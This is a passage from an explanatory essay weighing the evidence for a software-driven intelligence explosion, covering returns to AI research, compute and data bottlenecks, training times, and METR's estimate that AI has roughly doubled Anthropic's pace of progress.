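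The estimate uses a model from the Elasticity Institute. Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* describes the institute as a recently formed group of economists and credits it with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Chan and colleagues cite the same work to support the more optimistic view that the gains from newer AI systems are probably approaching the threshold for an explosion.

Much of the disagreement is about how much better software increases the supply of research. Chan and colleagues assume that under full automation, doubling software quality doubles the effective workforce. Naam starts from measurements of companies where people still do much of the work and better AI systems improve only part of it. If r were 1.39 and this weaker effect on the workforce explained all of Naam's shortfall, doubling software quality would currently enlarge the effective workforce by only about 5%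 to 10%.

Such a low figure is believable for today's companies, but it would probably rise as AI systems took over more tasks, so today's loop is a poor guide to full automation. But Chan and colleagues have no measurements from a fully automated company, so their doubling is an assumption. A moderate error in it would be enough to change the answer, because with r at 1.39 the workforce must grow by 65% just to keep the pace steady.

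Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists behind the model, call their choice of values "very loose" and a first draft in a research note for METR. Whitfill also co-wrote the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use. The two say the most uncertain relationship in the model is the effect of better AI systems on the rate of algorithmic progress. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A shortfall of five to ten times is therefore a reasonable reading of weak data, and Naam also presents it that way.

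Naam also points to Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. Both sides should expect this, even though it seems to count against an intelligence explosion, because progress speeds up only once the help from AI exceeds what a steady pace requires.

### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. According to Smith's summary of their paper *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

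Chan and colleagues agree that ideas are getting harder to find, and their calculation allows for it. The dispute is over whether research would grow fast enough to compensate, and the answer depends heavily on how research input is measured. Spending on AI research has risen very quickly, mostly because companies have bought so much compute. Ho and Whitfill's own estimates of r are 1.2 to 1.9 when they count papers, but about 0.96 when they count OpenAI's compute and staff.

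Patel's essay suggests that the effort past advances took might be a poor guide to future returns. AI systems have advanced quickly in mathematics by combining great persistence with an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, which lets them find many easy results that people had missed. If AI research contains similar results, its returns could be higher at first than the human record implies. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun gives some reason for doubt, because the agents found improvements easily at first but soon slowed down. Finding missed results would also produce a burst of progress rather than a lasting rise in r.

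Past prices also leave out the main effect of full automation, which is that AI researchers, unlike human ones, get cheaper as software improves. With r at 1.39, each doubling of software quality takes 1.65 times as much labour as the one before, at half the price per unit of labour, so the labour bill falls by about 18%. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much labour as the one before, and the bill rises by about 19%. A rising price today is therefore compatible with an explosion later, but a labour bill that kept rising after full automation would be strong evidence against one. This reasoning does not necessarily apply to the compute that researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that this compute accounts for about two-thirds of what OpenAI spends on research.

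## Compute, data and other bottlenecks

Chan and colleagues' fourth premise is that shortages of compute or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes need not stall the feedback loop. Any of these could be a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the pace of progress however much the others grow. The evidence on each differs a lot, and the most detailed work is on the compute researchers use for experiments.

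### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works better. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, millions of automated researchers would have to share roughly the number of experiments that thousands of human researchers run today. Cunningham and colleagues list three kinds of compute that could separately run short: compute for experiments, for running the automated researchers, and for training the next model.

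How much a shortage of compute matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't. Suppose a company has ten researchers, who each have one idea a week, and enough chips for ten experiments a week. It then adds 90 researchers but no chips. If researchers and experiments are perfect complements, progress is no faster, because 90 ideas a week go untested. If they are good substitutes, progress speeds up, because the extra researchers can discard weak ideas in advance, design more informative experiments and learn more from old results.

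The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures where a field lies between these extremes. In the standard formula,

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. The equal weights of one half are only for illustration. The table shows how fast research would go if K stayed at today's level of 1 while L grew. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

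| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 (weaker complements) | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 (the dividing line) | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No ceiling |

Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling, which can be very low or quite high. Ho and Whitfill assumed that σ was exactly 1 in their correction for fixed compute, which cut their estimates of r to a third.

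Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies. They gathered headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. The more companies increased their compute per employee in response, the higher σ must be.

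Their first version of the model counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58. On that estimate, when the price of compute halves relative to that of labour, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes, and an r above 1 would be enough for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, and progress could accelerate on fixed compute only if ideas got easier to find over time. In that case a fixed team of people could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

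The same purchases can suggest that compute and researchers are good substitutes or that they are not, depending on whether one counts compute or experiments. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages and a company buys six times as much compute per researcher. It has shifted heavily towards the cheaper input, as buyers do when inputs are substitutes. But suppose its largest training run has also become six times as big, and its experiments are a fixed fraction of that size. Each experiment now costs three times as much relative to wages, yet the company still buys as many per researcher as before. Since it did not cut back when the price tripled, researchers are probably not a good substitute for experiments.

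Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, if the price of compute is calculated differently. But even a σ of 0.89 allows a high ceiling, about 300 times today's speed with equal weights.

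Better algorithms do not by themselves remove the limit if useful experiments have to be near frontier scale. Suppose each experiment must use 1% as much compute as the largest training run, and a company has enough research chips for 30 experiments. A new method that doubles training efficiency lets the company repeat its old experiments with half the compute. But the method also makes the next frontier model more powerful, and testing ideas for that model still takes 1% of the compute of the largest run, so the company can still run only 30 experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs.

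They reply that this may not be necessary, because small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Developers already do this with "scaling laws": they train a series of small models, plot how the error falls as compute increases, and extend the curve to the size they want. If an experiment at a thousandth of the frontier scale is as informative as a full-sized one, the company can run a thousand times as many. But a one-off gain would only raise the limit on progress without removing it. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at prediction, so that experiments could use an ever smaller fraction of the company's compute.

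In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson adds an argument from history. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against perfect complements but weaker evidence against a ceiling, since companies were also hiring many more researchers, who could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

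Small experiments may also be misleading. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that, like the transformer, have a greater effect at larger scales. A company that tested everything on tiny models might reject its most valuable ideas.

Sceptics can also point to other industries. An estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about six times today's speed, and Davidson reports that economists' estimates imply ceilings between two and 100 times today's speed. He objects that in those studies the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measured the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And over longer periods, firms reorganise their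 work around whichever input is plentiful, which millions of fast AI researchers might do in weeks.

Davidson finds a ceiling below ten implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. Even so, Davidson gave only a 10% to 40% chance that an explosion would occur despite compute bottlenecks. This estimate used a demanding definition of an explosion, which required effective training compute to increase at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Chan and colleagues calculate that a tenfold pace requires only about a 360-fold improvement in software.

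The companies could probably narrow this dispute without new research, because they know how large their useful experiments are compared with their frontier training runs and whether that ratio has been shrinking.

### Data

Developers trained early language models mostly on text people had put on the internet, and that supply grows slowly. According to the newsletter *AI Forecasting*, Epoch AI researchers estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Companies often train a smaller model on more text than would be efficient for training alone, because the finished model is cheaper to run, but this uses up the supply sooner. If they train on five times the efficient amount, the estimated date is about 2027 instead of 2028.

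Chan and colleagues conclude that internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's pace of progress past 2028. That projection assumes that training runs keep growing, so the shortage might be less severe if companies were limited to a fixed amount of hardware. Demonstrations by human experts may not fill the gap, since people may struggle to show how to do something better than any person can.

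Developers have partly got round the limited supply of human writing with synthetic data, which AI systems generate. In mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, a model can learn from its own correct attempts, so the supply of data depends on compute rather than on how much people write.

The method works best where checking is fast and reliable. If a program takes a minute to test, one computer can run 1,440 tests in a day. If a biologist has to grow cells for a week to test a prediction, one experimental set-up yields 52 results a year, and some will be wrong because of contamination or chance. A laboratory can run many set-ups at once, but each costs money, and a faster AI system does not shorten the experiments.

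AI research is closer to programming, but testing a change at large scale can take weeks and many chips, so the shortage of compute can also limit the supply of this kind of data.

How much a data shortage would hurt depends on how much progress has come from data. Patel and Han tried to measure this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the network design and training procedure) and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten sets of relatively easy questions. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with a factor of 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

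The 2019 collection contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a separate model to predict which pages would be useful. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could make improvements like this by trial and error.

But the gains from filtering are limited, as Patel and Han acknowledge, because most of the collections they tested were selected from the same scrape of the web. Once someone has found the best pages, better filters can't add much. Further progress of this kind would then depend on new or synthetic text. Patel later cited the study as showing that better synthetic data had been one of the main improvements, but the study did not test synthetic data.

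The result may also not hold for larger models. Small models have little capacity, so poor text harms them more, and the main value of better designs may have been to make very large training runs possible. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, about half the threefold gain in an earlier estimate. They think this is partly because some improvements work only at larger scales. One varied collection of scientific papers, code and legal opinions did worse than the much smaller 2019 collection, though they expect it to do better with larger models. A company that relied on small experiments would face the same problem.

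Forethought examined a broader version of the data objection, that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It was sceptical that this or any other shortage of data would stop an explosion from accelerating. The objection is stronger for the rest of the economy than for AI research, where companies can record how their own staff and agents work. A shortage of data in other fields might therefore let automated AI research continue but make the resulting systems uneven, with abilities far ahead of people's in programming and only slightly better than today's systems in biology.

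### Tasks that remain with people

Suppose AI systems could do 90% of AI research instantly and at no cost, but could not help at all with the remaining 10%. A researcher who used to spend one hour of a ten-hour day on that remainder could now spend all ten hours on it, and so get through ten times as much research. No improvement in the AI systems could raise this further. Computer scientists know the rule as Amdahl's law, and it can be written as

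speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

where h is the share of the work that stays at human speed and s is how many times faster the rest becomes.

| Share left at human speed | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last few tasks therefore matter far out of proportion to their share of the work. Going from 50% automation to 90% raises the cap from twofold to tenfold, and going from 90% to 99% raises it to a hundredfold. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) built a more general model on the same idea, in which the gain to any field of research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

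The formula assumes that every project needs the same proportion of human work. A company could exceed the cap if it hired more people for the remaining tasks or found a way to skip some of those tasks. For example, if AI systems could not design evaluations, which METR found them poor at, a company might save time by reusing old ones. The results would be less certain, and errors might slow the company down later.

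The share of research tasks that only people can do need not stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a model in which AI progress shrinks that share and also gets more research out of each unit of compute. When the share is 10%, research can speed up at most tenfold. If each doubling of software quality also halved the share, that cap would rise to 20 and then to 40, and progress could keep accelerating. If the share stopped shrinking at 10%, the cap would stay at ten however cheap automated researchers became. The model leaves out limits on compute, so it can't show whether those limits and the need for human work would together slow progress more than either would alone.

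Chan and colleagues' main evidence on hard-to-automate tasks is also theoretical. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled an economy whose sectors benefit from one another's research. Automation creates two feedback loops in their model. In the technological loop, advances in one sector make research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. In the economic loop, greater output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the drag from diminishing returns. This result holds even if people still do some tasks, provided that automation of those tasks advances fast enough.

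In their simple simulation, AI systems do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth reaches infinity within six years. Chan and colleagues, assuming full automation and no bottlenecks, calculate that this would take about 19 months.

This result supports the fourth premise only indirectly. It covers hardware as well as software, and part of the acceleration comes from better chips and money reinvested from a growing economy, which a software-driven explosion would not have. The result also requires automation to be fast enough, and this is the main uncertainty. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow down the rest.

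### Processes that take time

Some steps take a long time even with enough labour and chips. The most important is training a new model, which can take three months or more. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier models have multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because longer runs would not make economic sense. A company that waits can start with better chips and methods, so a shorter run that begins later may outperform a very long one. Faster software progress would be a reason to make runs even shorter.

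Long training runs would not necessarily rule out progress at ten times today's pace, but they would require very large improvements from one model to the next. Software efficiency now rises about 1.6-fold in three months. At ten times that pace, it would double about every two weeks and rise about a hundredfold in three months. If every new model took three months to train, each would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last. The AI systems doing the research would also have to find all of those improvements without help from their more capable successors, which would not yet exist.

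Companies could get around this by using efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency quadruples, a company can repeat a three-month run in about three weeks, though the new model will be no more capable than the last one.

Davidson modelled the effect of retraining in a 2025 research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If training runs last 100 days when the explosion begins, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long, and more than seven months. Davidson concluded that retraining would slow an explosion but would not stop progress from accelerating. These multipliers cannot be applied directly to Chan and colleagues' 17 months, because for much of that time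 progress is slow enough for ordinary training runs to keep up.

Developers can also improve an existing model through more post-training or better tools. These changes take much less time than pre-training, and an AI system could make many of them in a row. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this could go. An agent that repeatedly redesigned the software around itself could complete a cycle in seconds, but Ord expects the gains would soon run out because the underlying model would stay the same.

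Ord analyses the general problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time. Ord proves that growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, only if the improvements add up without limit and the generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.

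Solomonoff's example meets the second condition, because each cycle takes half as long as the one before. If the cycles instead take one month, then half a month, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, although it rises very slowly. A thousand cycles take about seven and a half months and a million take about 14. Growth is then never singular, however much each cycle multiplies ability. When the cycles keep halving in length, growth is singular even if each one adds the same small amount.

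Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero, because any real improvement will take some minimum time, whether a human or an AI makes it. Once the loop reached that minimum, progress could continue at a fast but steady percentage rate if each cycle multiplied ability by the same factor. On this view, an explosion begins at the human pace, speeds up as AI systems take over the work, settles at a machine pace, and levels off as ability nears some limit.

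### Infinite growth and a tenfold speed-up

Most of these obstacles would prevent infinite growth, which an intelligence explosion does not require. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if progress never accelerated again. Similarly, Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity, but automating research would still probably produce a technological explosion.

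An obstacle has to be much stronger to keep the pace below ten times today's. The table gives rough thresholds for the three obstacles that have a simple formula, each considered alone. The first threshold uses equal weights for compute and labour.

| Obstacle | Prevents infinite growth if | Keeps the pace below ten times today's if |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | σ is below 1 and ideas do not get easier to find | σ is below about 0.77 |
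| Tasks that remain with people | Any fixed share remains | More than 10% of the work remains |
| Training time | Runs have any minimum length | Runs take three months and each new model is less than 100 times as efficient as the last |

The manufacturing estimate of 0.7 would be just low enough to keep the pace below the threshold, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would be far below it. Their first estimate would be well above it, as would the lower version of 0.89. There are no measurements from AI companies to compare with the thresholds for the other two obstacles.

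Obstacles that are minor on their own can also add up. Suppose 4% of the work in a typical project still needs people, another 4% is waiting for experiments that no one can shorten, and another 4% is waiting for training runs. Any one of these alone would limit the speed-up to 25 times. Together they limit it to about eight times, because 12% of the work still goes at its old speed. Chan and colleagues assess the bottlenecks one at a time and do not estimate their combined effect.

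## Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

Published assessments differ on whether AI is already speeding up AI progress. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Less than six weeks after their paper appeared, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind had reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress.

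### The threshold

Chan and colleagues base their statement on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In it, Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

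- The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes compute as well as labour. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
- The second quantity is how far the ECI score rises as software improves. They estimate 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 4.5 points for a doubling.
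- The third is how much research effort each extra ECI point adds. They found almost no evidence on this, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

The threshold is a gain in research productivity of about 15% (1 divided by 6.5) for each point a model's score rises. Raising the score by one point takes roughly 15% more software efficiency, and because ideas get harder to find, the company then needs about 15% more research effort to keep up its pace. If the better model supplies that effort, progress can continue at the same pace without new staff or chips, and if it supplies more, progress accelerates. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching models had made its research about 15% more productive.

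To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies did not consistently find that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same range.

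Even 9% is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain, read straightforwardly, would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI and technical staff who worked four times as fast. The post considers this very unlikely. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

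Labour is also only part of research effort. If its weight is one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point. That rate is a fifth of the threshold, close to Naam's estimate that the loop was five to ten times too weak.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

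An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This is the best reason to think the threshold is getting closer, but it does not show how close.

### More automation without faster progress

This condition does not include the share of research tasks that AI systems perform. If a company handed half of its research to agents that worked at the same speed and cost as its staff, its progress would not change. The fast-rising shares that Anthropic and OpenAI report are therefore only indirect evidence of acceleration.

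Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output would less than double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on experiments. Researchers therefore need to measure the pace of progress directly.

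### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR tried to determine whether AI was already speeding up AI progress at Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

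Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to appear to be moving fast, so an outside check is valuable, even if it relies on the company's data.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared growth in the scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports these results:

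| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty within one method of analysis, and the wider range comes from changing the method. At the bottom of that range, progress has hardly accelerated.

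METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers tune theirs, which would make the comparison misleading.

People also disagree about the shape of the trend. Anthropic's scores jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Such a jump might come from training a larger model, so it would not show that research had become faster.

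METR's data also include unreleased models, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz argues that these models rule out a single jump. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. On that reading, Anthropic has accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

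Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected the report. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not have settled the question either.

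Anthropic's estimates were similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Using one of the report's indicators, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

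Anthropic uses this factor of two in its safety policy to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

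### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 times, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

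Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that these seemingly modest effects require AI to help researchers a great deal. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from both software and training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If those matter equally and AI adds only labour, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times as much labour.

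Allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up and its causes, Cotra gets a range of roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times, which Cotra compares to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

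Earlier estimates were far lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. In the simplified version of Cotra's model above, making all research labour 1.6 times as fast would speed up overall progress by only about 13%. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

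Three things could explain the gap between that figure and METR's result: AI's help may have grown about sixfold within months, other causes may account for more of the acceleration than METR guesses, or labour may replace experiments more easily than Cotra's model assumes, so that a smaller gain in labour would be enough. The evidence Anthropic redacted might show which explanation is right, because it includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

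### Evidence of steady progress

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

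The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true despite the apparent reversal, because AI could be supplying much of the extra research effort that even a steady pace requires.

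The public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index also gives sceptics some support. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November, five points above the record GPT-6 Astra had set about two months earlier. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would have taken about four months. But a single fast step is weak evidence of a new trend, since new models often score above or below the trend line.

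In April, Epoch AI fitted straight lines and various curves to four measures of AI capability, and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found that progress had accelerated on three of the measures, and that the acceleration came from reasoning models. Developers created these models by changing how they train and run them, so progress can accelerate without AI doing much of the research.

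### How the findings fit together

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because METR's main estimate covers one company, Google's covers another, and the public index tracks the best released model from any company. Anthropic could have doubled its pace while Google's stayed the same. The public index would then show a smaller change, particularly if Anthropic's most capable models were still unreleased.

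METR compares progress before and after October 2025, while Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year covers both periods together. Fitting a single line to two years of scores can partly hide a faster second year. The 9% estimate also relies on older evidence, mostly from the first half of 2026, while METR's assessment continued until the end of October.

Finally, progress on a company's index could speed up while progress on other abilities, such as choosing research directions, remains much slower. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

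AI progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably a substantial cause, but the evidence does not establish that the pace has doubled. The evidence that progress has sped up across the whole industry is weaker still.

### What a doubled pace would lead to

Doubling the pace of AI progress would fall short of an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. The pace would have to rise another fivefold to reach the tenfold level in their calculation. Doubling would still be a large change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines software efficiency with training compute, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 8%.

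Nor does a doubled pace mean that the feedback loop has become self-sustaining. Suppose that the loop has half the strength it needs. If staff and new chips produce 100 units of progress, the better AI systems that result add 50 more, those add another 25, and so on, for a total of 200. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, as long as staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, the pace eventually settles at

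new pace = old pace / (1 − s)

where s is the strength of the loop, the product of the three quantities in their condition. With s at 0.5, the pace doubles. With s at 0.6, which is what 9% per point against a threshold of 15% amounts to, it rises 2.5-fold. METR's result is therefore about what one would expect from a loop that is still well below the threshold. The pace could even reach ten times its old level with s at 0.9, but only for as long as companies kept adding staff and chips.

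The difference between these cases would appear over time. The table applies the growth equation to three companies that have each just doubled their pace of software progress. The calculation assumes that λ and β are both 1, and that software efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year before AI began to help.

| How AI's help changes | Pace after one and two years if staff and compute keep growing | Pace after one and two years if they stop growing |
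|---|---|---|
| It stays at today's level | 1.2, then 1.1 | 0.6, then 0.4 |
| It grows as software improves, at half the threshold | 2.0, then 2.0 | 1.0, then 0.6 |
| It grows as software improves, at 10% above the threshold | 10, then no finite answer | 2.6, then 3.6 |

A one-off gain in productivity speeds up research only briefly, because faster progress soon uses up the easier ideas. In this example, AI's contribution to research effort has to triple every year to keep progress at twice its old pace. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice its old pace through 2027, AI's contribution must still be growing, unless something else is keeping the pace up.

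Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect AI to help researchers more and more as it improves. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The third row gives a similarly abrupt result, but only if the loop is above the threshold, and the doubled pace alone is not evidence that it is.

While companies keep expanding, even a rising pace would not show that progress is self-sustaining. If the loop strengthened from 0.5 to 0.75, the pace would go from two to four times its old level and still not be self-sustaining. The right-hand column gives a clearer test because, with staff and compute held constant, progress speeds up only when the loop is above the threshold.

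Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips to measure AI's effect on progress, so researchers would have to estimate how much of any acceleration came from added staff and compute. To do that, they need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI systems for research. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

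## Why it could be the most consequential development in history

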